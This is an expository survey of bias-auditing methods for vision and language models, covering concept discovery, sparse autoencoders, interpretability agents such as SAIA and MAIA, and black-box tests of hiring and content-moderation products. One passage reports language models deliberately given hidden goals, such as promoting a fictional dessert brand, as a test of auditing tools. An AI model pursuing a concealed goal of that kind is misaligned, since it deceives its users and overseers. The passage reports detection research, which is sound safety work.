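Teotia and colleagues needed a list of concepts, and Sarridis and colleagues needed a list of regions. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, need neither. Their method uses pictures with ordinary labels but no labels for groups or attributes. For a classifier that decides whether someone is blond, it works as follows:

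1. **Record.** The auditor collects the pictures that the model called blond, cuts them into patches, and records the activity that each patch produces in a late layer.
2. **Split into concepts.** A program finds ten patterns of activity that can be added together in different amounts to approximate every patch. The amounts can't be negative, which tends to produce patterns that people can recognise, such as a hair texture or a kind of background. Each pattern is a candidate concept.
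3. **Correct the mistakes.** For each misclassified picture, the auditor calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the internal activity to correct the answer, and makes that change.
4. **Score.** The auditor checks which concepts the correction switches on or off.

The bias score of a concept is

S = ½ × (A + R)

where A is the share of missed blond people for whom the correction adds the concept, and R is the share of people wrongly called blond for whom it removes the concept. Changes in the opposite direction count as negative.

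A blond person the model fails to identify as blond already has blond hair, so the correction probably adds something else the model associates with being blond. A person wrongly called blond doesn't have blond hair, so the correction probably removes a misleading cue. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as likely biases.

#### Results on CelebA

The researchers trained ten such classifiers on CelebA pictures chosen so that hair colour and gender were strongly correlated, and found about three biased concepts in each. They removed these concepts from the classifiers' internal activity without retraining them.

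| | Accuracy for everyone | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| Biased concepts removed | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| Same number of random concepts removed | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The groups are blond and non-blond men and women. The gain of about 10 points suggests that the classifiers did use some of these concepts. But the results of removing random concepts varied widely (±17.9 points for the worst group), so the comparison between the last two rows is weak. Methods that retrain a model using group labels reach 81% to 89% for the worst group, so the concepts probably account for only part of the problem.

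None of the concepts correlated strongly with gender. They included hair texture and length, lips and facial hair, the eye area and its make-up, foreheads, and background colour. These are more useful for a feature audit than a single "gender" concept would be, because an auditor can change make-up or a background and measure the effect. The blond hair concept is harder to interpret because its patches show long blond hair. It may represent hair colour, which the classifier is supposed to use, or hair length, which is a misleading cue.

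#### Which concepts recur

Training starts from random values, so two classifiers trained on the same pictures can end up with different features. Across the ten runs on CelebA, the concept showing long blond hair was common, the one showing lips and facial hair appeared fairly often in varying forms, and the one showing background colour was uncommon. For a classifier of land birds and water birds, dense vegetation and open water recurred consistently, autumn leaves appeared in about half of the runs, and coastlines appeared in about a fifth.

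A feature list made for one model may be wrong for another, even if both have the same design and training data. Some of the difference between their lists may come from the step that splits a model's internal activity into concepts. An auditor can check this by repeating that step several times on a single model.

The method also misses features. It learns from the model's errors, and a very accurate model makes few. It works on small patches, so it can't treat a cue as one concept if the cue is spread across the whole face. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers gave each digit its own colour in 95% of the training pictures. The nines were grey, and the method missed their colour cue in all ten runs, though it found the cue for the other digits. The researchers suspect that the model treated grey as a default and didn't encode it strongly.

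### Sparse autoencoders and missed detections

Methods that name individual units run into trouble when a unit responds to several unrelated things. Freiesleben shows one whose preferred images seem to contain cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate such mixtures. It takes the first model's internal activity x and approximates it as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

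Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f is the strength of one feature. The list may contain thousands or even a million features, but training pushes nearly all their strengths to zero for any one input. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Those inputs reveal what a feature responds to, but not what it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to the ones that are known to activate it. They measured this in a language model, Gemma 2 2B:

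1. They collected 15 passages that activated the feature.
2. They gave these to another language model and had it write 10 similar passages.
3. They ran the new passages through the first model and its autoencoder.
4. They calculated the share of new passages on which the feature activated.

They didn't give the writing model a description of the feature, because an inaccurate description could make a good feature look unreliable.

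Most features scored well. But of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor passages did not cause these failures. Human judges, who didn't know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its known examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

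Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages leave out rare features and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders.

#### Sensitivity by group

Tian and colleagues tested only text and did not compare demographic groups, but an auditor could take the same measurement in an image model for each group separately, using pictures of people who wear glasses. The detection rate defined earlier would be the share of a group's pictures on which a glasses feature activates. Pictures without glasses would give the false alarm rate. With 100 pictures per group, a gap between detection rates of 90% and 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 41 points. With only 10 per group, the number Tian and colleagues used per feature,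 the same gap could easily be due to chance. The glasses should also look alike in both groups, or a difference in frames could be mistaken for a difference in age.

A model may detect glasses even when one feature for them has a low activation rate. Tian and colleagues describe a known fault called feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to activate because a more specific one such as "algebra" has activated. An autoencoder could similarly have one feature for glasses and another for older men with glasses. The general feature would then fail to activate for older men whose glasses the model had detected. The auditor should therefore look for related features before reporting a gap, and count a detection if any of them activates.

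### Testing whether the model uses a feature

A unit can respond to glasses without affecting the model's answer. Freiesleben argues that a unit represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and removing or altering the unit changes how the concept affects the model's predictions. Network Dissection tests only the first condition. He also cites an earlier study in which removing units reduced performance on the affected classes by only about 8% on average.

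Bau and colleagues found a larger effect when they later repeated the ski resort test for all 365 scene types. Removing the 20 most important units for each type cut its accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. This is good evidence that the network depends on a few units for each scene. But the researchers chose those units by their effect on accuracy, not by their names, so the result doesn't show that any particular unit with a convincing name matters.

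An auditor can run the same test for an accessory by setting the glasses units to zero and rerunning a smile classifier on people who wear glasses. If the scores return to what they were for the same people without glasses, the classifier was using those units. If the scores don't change, the classifier may not use glasses, or other units may carry the same information. One network had 37 airplane units, for example, so removing a few would probably change little.

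#### Race information that an autoencoder missed

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) shows that a model can contain decision-relevant information that no single feature represents. Tripathy and Buckmann tested the language model Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, one associated with Black Americans and the other with white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with white-associated names, and its decisions differed in only 22 pairs.

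The researchers took the model's average internal activity for the Black-associated names and subtracted its average for the white-associated names. They added multiples of this difference to the model's activity for individual applications. In some middle layers, adding 40 times the difference turned nearly all of 32 approved applications with white-associated names into denials. Subtracting multiples of the difference had little effect. A second model, Qwen2.5, showed the reverse pattern, and a third, Llama 3.1, gave no reliable result.

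The researchers also searched four layers of Gemma for features related to race, using ready-made autoencoders with about 16,000 features each. They ranked the features by how much their activity varied with the race associated with the name, but the top ones had no recognisable connection to race. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to separate it.

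The average difference was only about 1% of the size of the model's normal activity, so multiplying it by 40 made a far larger change than a name ever does. The experiment therefore shows that race information can alter decisions when amplified, but not that it did so in the unmodified model. As a check, the researchers used differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But those differences were also much smaller to begin with, so the comparison would be more convincing if the interventions had been equally strong.

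Even so, a feature list is a set of hypotheses that can leave out something important. An auditor who relied on the autoencoders' list would have had no reason to test race. Comparing paired applications revealed the information only because the researchers already knew which attribute to vary.

#### Reusing a list for a new model

To make such a list, the auditor normally has to train a new autoencoder and interpret its features for every model, which takes a lot of work. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to avoid this by building one library of 65,536 features from four language models. To add a new model, they fit a linear conversion from the library's features to the new model's activity, then train a small extra autoencoder on whatever the library can't reproduce.

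When the researchers gave two new models hidden goals, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, the extra autoencoder ranked the planted goal first in all six test runs. But the library failed to account for 59% of the variation in one new model's activity and 73% in the other's, compared with 31% to 53% for the models used to build it. The new features outside the library also have no names yet. Wu and Che generate names automatically, treat each one as a hypothesis, and check it with new examples, altered prompts and interventions on the feature.

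## Agents that guess a feature and generate images to test it

Some researchers now have a language model propose a feature, generate pictures to test the guess and revise it if the scores don't fit. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, the source of the altered glasses detectors described earlier, presents one such program, SAIA (Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent). SAIA works on any vision model that gives pictures a score, so the auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an agent that only observes behaviour can't explain a model's mechanism, but its conclusions are still useful if they predict what the model does with new inputs.

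### The search, step by step

SAIA consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that also accepts images, and a set of tools that it operates by writing short Python programs. The user gives it a model to examine and a target, such as "suit". The search then runs as follows:

1. SAIA retrieves the 15 pictures that score highest for the target in ImageNet, a large photo collection.
2. It lists features that might explain the high scores.
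3. It generates new pictures and edits existing ones to test each guess, for example by changing a suit's colour, and updates the list after seeing the scores.
4. It states its conclusion in a sentence.
5. A separate language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. All 20 contain the target, but only the first ten contain the suspected feature. An image generator produces the pictures, and the examined model scores them.
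6. If the two sets' average scores are far enough apart, the search ends. Otherwise SAIA receives the pictures and scores, along with ten high-scoring real photographs, and begins another round.

The search runs for at most ten rounds and returns the conclusion that best matched the scores. Most searches need two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

The poster for *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* shows the agent, SAIA, testing a suit detector with a hidden bias towards men. SAIA first tested black suits, then office settings, and concluded that the detector relied on offices. That conclusion failed a check, in which some office pictures scored low and some pictures set elsewhere scored high. In the next round, SAIA compared men with women and concluded that the detector relied on male wearers. This time,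 among the pictures shown on the poster, those expected to score high scored 0.65 to 0.75, and those expected to score low scored 0.17 to 0.27.

SAIA's instructions guide its search by listing kinds of bias to consider, including variation by race, gender and age, so it doesn't have to propose a gender bias unaided.

### MAIA, the earlier version

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, SAIA's predecessor. MAIA ran on an older language model, GPT-4V, but had similar tools and also revised its guesses between experiments. The main difference is that MAIA stops when it reaches a conclusion, while SAIA tests the conclusion on new pictures and resumes the search if the conclusion fails.

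MAIA's strongest result on misleading cues came from improving a dog-breed classifier. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared against its own kind of background, and the test pictures paired them differently. Without any background labels, MAIA examined 50 of the classifier's units and selected the 22 that appeared to respond to the breed regardless of background. A new final stage built on these 22 units classified 83.7% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 73.1% for the original classifier and 77.9% for a final stage using all 50 units.

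Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to look for biases in an ordinary object classifier, but they call this work exploratory and say it revealed only broad kinds of failure. They warn that people still need to supervise the agent, because it can favour its first guess or draw conclusions from too few images, and that a bias may exist even if MAIA doesn't find it. Researchers still use MAIA to name visual concepts, as in *AnyBottle* (2026).

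### A benchmark of 130 faulty models

Nobody has a complete list of the features a real model relies on, so it is hard to check whether an agent has found the right ones. SAIA's developers therefore built 130 models with known faults. Each combines two existing programs. One scores how clearly the target object appears in the picture, and the other checks a condition, such as whether a bus is red or a bird is on a beach. For conditions about people, the second program is a FairFace classifier that estimates age or gender.

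If O is the object score, the combined model returns

- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the object is absent
- O if the object is present and the condition holds
- (1 − α) × O if the object is present but the condition fails

where α sets the strength of the reliance. Take a glasses detector that relies on older wearers and a pair of glasses with an object score of 0.80. On an older person the score stays at 0.80. On a younger person it falls to 0.40 if α is 0.5, and to 0.08 if α is 0.9.

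This formula comes from the poster. The paper's main text describes α as multiplying the score, so a higher α would mean weaker reliance, but it also states that a higher α means stronger reliance. The poster's formula supports the second reading, and so do the results, since the agent did better at α = 0.9 than at 0.5. The appendix is also inconsistent, because it describes α = 1 as "no discount" but reports that accuracy collapses as α rises above 0.5.

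The 18 kinds of reliance are five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state (such as an open umbrella) and four demographic conditions (female, male, young and old). Sixty models rely on a demographic condition. Half of them follow a stereotype, such as an apron detector that favours women, and the other half reverse one. The two glasses detectors described earlier are one of each.

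These sixty models are good examples of unequal detection, but none relies on an accessory to judge something else about a person, as a smile classifier might rely on glasses. None has a condition based on race or skin tone. Because every model has a planted reliance, the benchmark can't measure how often SAIA would report a reliance that doesn't exist.

The planted reliances are also very strong. Even the weaker setting halves the score, whereas removing glasses barely changed the score of one of Goyal and colleagues' gender classifiers. An agent that finds the planted reliances could easily miss an effect that small.

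### Results on the benchmark

The researchers measured each conclusion's predictiveness by generating ten pictures that should score high according to the conclusion and ten that should score low, then counting how many scored as predicted. Guessing would be right about half the time. The predictiveness of SAIA's conclusions rose over successive rounds at both strengths of reliance and approached that of the true description.

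SAIA also outperformed three alternatives. The first described what the highest-scoring pictures had in common, without running any experiments. The second was a version of MAIA with the same language model and tools as SAIA. The third ran ten such agents and kept the most predictive conclusion. SAIA's advantage over the third suggests that revising a conclusion helps more than making many separate attempts.

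Predictiveness somewhat favors SAIA, because SAIA uses nearly the same test to decide when to stop. The researchers therefore also showed GPT-4 the true description of each model and two conclusions, one from SAIA and one from an alternative, and asked which was closer to the truth. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's conclusion 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative, where 50% would mean no difference. At α = 0.5, it favored SAIA by a smaller margin. SAIA therefore has a real but modest advantage, though a conclusion can win this comparison without being correct.

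#### Models with two reliances

Ten more models each relied on two attributes. Five gave a high score only if both were present. For example, one tie detector required a man in an office. The other five used the same pairs but gave a high score if either attribute was present.

| | SAIA found both | SAIA found one | SAIA found neither | MAIA found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
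| Either attribute enough | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. With only five models in each group, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Still, the researchers suggest a plausible reason for it, which is that SAIA stops searching once one attribute explains the scores well enough. SAIA examined a bench detector that accepted either wooden benches or beach settings, and concluded that the detector favoured traditional park benches in natural settings. It probably reached this conclusion because such benches are often wooden.

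This weakness matters when auditing classifiers that judge people, because a classifier can have several independent shortcuts. If either lipstick or earrings is enough to raise a smile score, an agent that finds lipstick may stop before it finds earrings. An auditor could reduce this risk by running the search again on pictures without lipstick.

### Reliances found in CLIP and YOLOv8

The researchers then tried SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the detector YOLOv8, using a version of YOLOv8 trained for self-driving cars. They checked SAIA's conclusions on both real photographs and generated images. The table gives the average scores with and without the suspected feature.

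| Model and target | Suspected feature | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

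All the differences are in the expected direction, but the evidence is uneven. For a fifth target, CLIP's "wine glass", the scores on real photographs were nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.20. YOLOv8's large gap for pedestrians could be dangerous if the detector misses people who cross outside crosswalks. However, photographs with crosswalks may also show people closer up or less obstructed, so the crosswalk may not explain the whole gap.

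All four targets in the table are people, yet none of the features concerns their gender, age or race. CLIP and YOLOv8 could still have demographic bias, since SAIA may have stopped looking once it found an effect of setting or pose.

### Assumptions in the agent and its tools

SAIA's conclusions were less predictive for the reversed demographic models, such as the glasses detector that favours younger wearers, than for models that follow a stereotype. The conclusions still improved over successive rounds. The researchers think the language model's assumptions limit which guesses it makes and bias how it interprets the results. Such an agent is therefore probably better at confirming familiar stereotypes than at finding biases nobody anticipated, even though finding those biases is the main reason to use one.

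The image generator may contribute to the problem. When prompted for a person wearing a tie, SAIA's generator almost always drew a man. If a tie detector gives women higher scores, nearly all of these pictures will score low, and the agent will have few or no high-scoring ones to compare them with.

The researchers tested this risk on a tie detector that favours men. They changed "a person" in SAIA's image prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in five different proportions, from all men to all women. SAIA found the detector's reliance on gender every time, although it needed more rounds when most of the images showed men. This is encouraging, but the detector followed the stereotype, so the test didn't cover the harder case of a detector that goes against it. In another test, the researchers made half of the prompts produce unrelated images. SAIA ignored these images or changed the experiment in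 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the unrelated images could have affected its conclusion.

Stating the person's group in every request keeps the generator from choosing one by default. Editing existing photographs may help too. Nair and colleagues found that most of the editors they tested made requested changes about equally well across genders and skin tones, and did no better when the change fit a gender stereotype. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their face edits may have altered apparent age or expression.

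*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard et al., 2025) retrieves existing images that match descriptions of possible biases and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. Using existing images instead of generated ones removes the generator's assumptions, but the retrieved images can differ in many ways besides the suspected feature.

### From finding a reliance to measuring it

SAIA produces a sentence such as "the detector favours older people wearing glasses". An auditor also needs to know how much lower the scores are for younger wearers, and whether the gap is the same for women and men. The 20 pictures in SAIA's final check are far too few to measure these differences. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the auditor generates ten separate pictures with glasses and ten without for each of two groups. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups' effects would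 be about ±0.25, so a true difference of 0.10 would usually go undetected.

Measurement also needs control edits like those described earlier. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which studies how vision-language models recognise objects, calculates

reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a matched control edit

In one test, the misleading edit adds the name of an absent object to the picture, and the control adds the name of an object that is present. Subtracting the control error rate from the misleading-edit error rate removes the effect of adding any word. An auditor could test glasses the same way, calculating the difference separately for each group.

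*StylisticBias* (2026) changes one visual attribute of a generated face and measures how much more or less often a vision-language model chooses the favourable of two descriptions. It repeats each question with the descriptions in a different order and with different random seeds, so that the effects of order and seed aren't mistaken for an effect of the attribute. Because the attributes are chosen beforehand, this kind of test complements an agent's search. The agent can suggest which attributes to test, and comparing the faces with and without each change then shows how large the effect is.

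### Searches for what makes a job candidate win

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) say they inherit SAIA's approach to diagnosing models, but they use a similar search to study choices instead of recognition. They asked nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to choose between pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. The job candidates were 100 artificial people.

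A language model proposed changes to each picture, an image editor made them, and another model compared the result with the current best version. One of the three search methods kept the new version only if the comparing model chose it regardless of which picture came first. A single round of editing raised the chance of selection by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 across the four tasks, and two of the search methods usually raised it further.

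Another program then summarized the changes. For job candidates, all three methods replaced casual clothes with business clothes, moved people into offices and added eyewear. One method also removed sunglasses and replaced traditional clothing with suits. These results suggest specific features to test, including some that are more common in particular groups.

Cherep and colleagues checked their findings by giving an image editor the whole list of changes at once, and the resulting pictures of people did slightly better than those from the original search. Because the changes were made together, this doesn't show that glasses alone help a candidate. They may have contributed, or merely accompanied the suits and smiles. Some edits also changed the person too much. When two people independently tried to match the original pictures with the edited ones, both failed on 10 of the 100 candidates,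 although two of the originals looked alike to begin with.

The statistical analysis has no variable for the candidates' gender, age or race, so it can't show whether the same clothes and glasses help everyone equally. An auditor would have to test each item separately within each group to find out.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for biases in language models. Its method generates suspected biases and altered texts to test them, then looks for factors that change a model's decisions but never appear in its written reasoning.

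## Tests of hiring tools and other systems in use

Cherep and colleagues tested general-purpose models on a hiring task they designed. Many employers instead use specialized products, whose vendors seldom let outsiders examine the model. A tester can still open an account, submit recordings or pictures, and read the scores.

### Retorio's video interviews

Retorio, a start-up in Munich, sold software that rated job applicants' personalities from short videos. It scored the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The company said the software analyzed voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. Journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster published a test of it in February 2021.

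*Blackbox Reporting* (2023), Bayerischer Rundfunk's handbook on investigating algorithms, describes the method. The team made several hundred clips in two ways. An actress answered the same interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. Video producers also digitally altered recordings of a larger, more diverse group. Each comparison changed one factor, as in the counterfactual pairs described earlier.

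The handbook says the results sometimes differed considerably but gives no figures. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports the direction of the main shifts:

| Person | Change | Effect on the personality scores |
|---|---|---|
| White actress | Glasses | Less conscientious |
| White actress | Headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| Black woman | Darker video | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
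| Asian man | Bookshelf or art in the background | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

The actress's results also changed with her hair and clothes. Changing the sound made little difference, although the company said the software analyzed voices.

The edited videos are the stronger evidence. The Asian man's words, face and movements came from the same recording each time, so his performance can't explain the shift. The actress had to perform again for each outfit, and nobody repeats an expression exactly. Several takes in the same outfit would show how much her scores varied from one performance to the next.

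These results don't show a difference between groups. Glasses lowered one white woman's conscientiousness score, but they might have a larger, smaller or opposite effect on an older man's. Inverse says the darkened video hints at racial bias, but notes that the same fault could harm anyone with a poor camera. To find out whether race matters, a tester would have to darken white participants' videos by the same amount and compare the changes in score.

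### The company's reply

Retorio replied that the software takes such factors into account "just like in a normal job interview". Human interviewers probably do react to glasses and headscarves, but the software's score is meant to measure conscientiousness. The actress was equally conscientious with and without glasses, so if her two scores differ, at least one is wrong.

An employer filling a job with customers might reasonably care how applicants dress, and could ask for a separate rating of that. But if clothing changes the conscientiousness score, a recruiter reading the profile can't tell that it did. It is harder to justify counting a headscarf, which many women wear for religious reasons, or a bookshelf, which depends on the applicant's home.

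The reply also conflicts with the company's marketing. In *Template interal Employees*, a text for customers to send to their staff, Retorio says that unconscious influences affect everyone's decisions and that its software can help "eliminate discrimination, sexism and racism". Retorio can't promise to correct interviewers' biases and also defend its scores by pointing out that interviewers have the same biases. Drage and Mackereth (2022) examined similar claims by Retorio and two competitors in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* and found them misleading.

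The template also promises a view of applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters". If this means the software learned from recruiters' ratings, it may also have learned their reactions to glasses and bookshelves.

Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger gave another defense in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*, calling the product "an assisting tool" that people use alongside their own judgment, not an automatic filter. One customer in the article used it this way. He invited most candidates to a Retorio interview regardless of his impression from the first call, and treated the result as one of many pieces of information.

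But Retorio also told Munich Startup that its software assesses applicants without anyone needing to watch the video. A recruiter who skips the video won't know that the applicant wore glasses, and even one who watches it has no reason to connect the glasses with a low score. In advice published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the reporter Hilke Schellmann suggests asking employers who make this defense why they would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a ranking and then ignore it.

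Software can also spread a bias more widely than an interviewer can, because a product that penalizes glasses can do so at every employer that uses it, while an applicant who meets one interviewer with that prejudice may meet another without it. In Fortune (2026), Kathleen Creel, a professor at Northeastern University, makes a similar point about another hiring product, warning that a dominant vendor's quirks can affect an entire sector.

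### Nonsense answers

The MIT Technology Review reporters tested two other products by changing something that should affect the score. Schellmann answered in English in a telephone interview with Curious Thing's software and scored 8.5 out of 9 for her English. She then answered every question by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud, and scored 6. A repeat gave the same score.

She also read the German article to MyInterview's software, which rated her a 73% match for the job and placed her in the top half of the test applicants. The software transcribed the German as meaningless English. A psychologist working with the company said it had inferred her personality traits from her voice, not from what she said.

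One applicant who answers in German and scores 6 out of 9 is enough to show that a test of English is invalid. Measuring how glasses affect scores takes many more recordings, because the effect may be small and may vary between people.

### A bra and a bare chest

Bayerischer Rundfunk also tested four commercial services that rate how sexually suggestive a picture is. The team submitted more than 3,000 pictures of people in clothes ranging from underwear to sportswear to business wear. The services tended to rate pictures of women as more suggestive than those of men, which can make women's pictures less visible online.

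One of the reporters, Maximilian Osenstätter, then stood bare-chested in front of a camera. Two of the four services gave him a low score for suggestiveness. When he put on a black bra, both rated the video as very suggestive, although the bra covered more of his chest.

The same man appeared in both versions, so a difference between men and women can't explain the change. The bra is the most likely cause. Even if a bra had the same effect for every wearer, most of the people affected would be women, as with lipstick and smile scores. The large set of pictures revealed the gap between groups, and this comparison suggested that bras contribute to it.

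### Eight generated portraits

The Retorio test inspired an experiment on hairstyles in August 2025. Janice Gassam Asare, an organizational psychologist, published it under the username janicejnice in *I Tested AI on Different Black Hairstyles. The Results Surprised Me*. She had ChatGPT's image generator make a picture of a Black woman with long straight hair and a white shirt, then change the hair to a big afro, long braids and a very short afro. She also had it make four pictures of a white woman, with long straight blonde hair, a pixie cut, long curls and a bob.

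Asare submitted the pictures to Clarifai and Amazon Rekognition, which analyze images and faces, and asked the chatbot Claude which ones looked most professional and most intelligent. None of the three is a hiring product.

All three tools rated the Black woman most professional with straight hair. Of her four pictures, only the one with braids received no intelligence-related tags from Clarifai or Rekognition, and its happiness rating was lower than for straight hair or the big afro. Claude rated the braids favorably and chose the short afro as the most intelligent-looking. It rated the white woman highest with the pixie cut and bob and lower with curls.

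The experiment used one image per hairstyle, so it shows only that the tools gave these particular pictures different results. It can't show that the braids caused the differences, because the generator may have changed more than the hair. A weaker smile alone could explain the lower happiness rating. The missing intelligence tags could also be due to chance, since a tool that left them out for one of the four pictures at random would leave them out for the braids a quarter of the time.

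Rekognition's face comparison gave a similarity of 0% between the pictures of the Black woman with a big afro and with a short afro, and Asare warns that identity checks may fail for Black women who change their hair. But it also gave 0% between the pictures of the white woman with long straight hair and with a bob, so the test doesn't show that the problem is worse for Black women. The image generator may have drawn two different faces in each pair. Asare told it to keep everything else the same only for the bob.

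The comparison between the two women has other problems. The white woman never had braids or an afro, and Asare introduced her to Claude as "my friend Karen", which added a name. The result for braids is still worth following up in a test that uses many different faces for each hairstyle and has people check that nothing else has changed.

### Equal smiles and unequal emotion scores

In 2018, Lauren Rhue matched different people by their smiles and compared racial groups, rather than changing a feature on one person. According to her summary for The Conversation, she ran 400 official portraits of basketball players from the 2016–17 NBA season through two products that scored emotions, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. The players were similar in age, gender and clothing, and they all faced the camera.

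Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, nearly equal smile scores of 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. Yet it rated Collison 39.2% happy and 27% angry, and Hayward 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry. Microsoft's product rated both men over 90% happy, but it also gave Collison a small score for contempt and Hayward none.

On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's product rated them three times as contemptuous. After Rhue matched players by their smiles, the differences remained at every level of smiling with Face++, but mainly for ambiguous expressions with Microsoft's product.

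The design rules out a difference in measured smiles as the whole explanation, but doesn't identify what raised the anger scores. The players could still differ in beards, eyebrows, hairstyles or lighting. The smile scores may also be biased. If a product underestimates Black players' smiles, matching by its scores would pair broader smiles on Black players with weaker ones on white players, which would make the gap in anger scores even harder to justify.

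These results are now mainly of historical interest. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove emotion scores from its face service. It is unclear whether Face++ still offers them, but Clarifai and Rekognition still rated emotions in Asare's test.

### Scores for a thousand real applicants

In a much larger study, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 real applicants to different kinds of interview or to none. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then both scored 1,019 recorded interviews. The random assignment let the researchers test whether the kind of interview affected who continued with the application. The comparison of AI and human scores doesn't depend on it, because both scored the same people.

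The table shows each group's average score, in standard deviations above or below the average for the same job and type of evaluator. The minority group consists mainly of Black and Hispanic applicants.

| Group | AI tool | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.14 | −0.05 |
| Men | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Under-represented minorities | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| White and Asian applicants | −0.06 | +0.06 |

The scores are relative, so if one group does better under the AI tool, another must do worse. Shortlists based on the AI scores contained over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority applicants than those based on the recruiters' scores. The AI scores were also generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' success in the job market a year later.

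The AI tool read only transcripts, so glasses, headscarves and bookshelves could not affect its scores directly. The recruiters watched or listened to the interviews. Hiding applicants' appearance and voices may have helped women and minorities, but the tool also judged the answers differently than the recruiters did. Having recruiters score only the transcripts would help separate these explanations.

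Group averages don't show which features of an answer produced its score. A tool could rate women higher on average and still penalize women who mention a career break. Testers could check this by adding a career break to some transcripts and changing nothing else. They would also need to check whether the transcription software makes more mistakes with some accents.

Results for one product may not apply to another. Pymetrics software scores applicants on online games. Fortune reports that a study of applicants screened by the software found "clear racial disparities" in their outcomes.

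### Unstable scores and changing products

A live product may give the same input different scores. In early 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, through free trials. Talenteria scored identical CVs, submitted to ten identical listings for a legal job, between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. Its automated video interviewer scored identical scripted answers for the same job between 4.9 and 6.0.

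Variation this large could hide the effect of an accessory or be mistaken for one. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a tester who compares one video with glasses and one without would have a 95% margin of error of about ±1.1 points. With 20 videos of each kind, the margin would fall to about ±0.25, but making and submitting that many for every accessory and group takes a lot of work.

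Testing the whole product can reveal faults that testing the scoring model alone would miss. Privacy International set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6, a threshold that fell within the range of scores for identical CVs. The platform then rejected two candidates who had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Recruiters also couldn't correct a score at the time, though Talenteria says they now can.

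Companies also change their products, often without making the old version available for retesting. Talenteria told Privacy International that it had since updated its AI models and scoring, so some of the results might no longer apply. HireVue, another hiring company, had stopped using AI to analyze applicants' videos by the time Drage and Mackereth wrote in 2022. Testers who keep their original recordings can resubmit them after an update to see whether the same glasses or bookshelf still changes the score.

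Testers can reproduce a shift in scores without knowing what inside the model caused it. The Bavarian journalists found that a bookshelf in the background changed Retorio's scores, but they could not tell whether the software had detected a bookshelf or reacted to the colors and edges behind the man's head. They could have tested this without access to the model's internals by replacing the bookshelf with a patterned wall in similar colors.

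## Building a test set for one model's features

An auditor who suspects that a smile classifier relies on glasses needs pictures of people with and without them in every demographic group, and existing collections rarely contain enough. The auditor can instead build a tailored test set, meaning evaluation data that covers the features one particular model uses, across demographic groups. The procedure would be:

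1. List the features the model may use. An agent such as SAIA, the model's internals and its mistakes can all suggest candidates.
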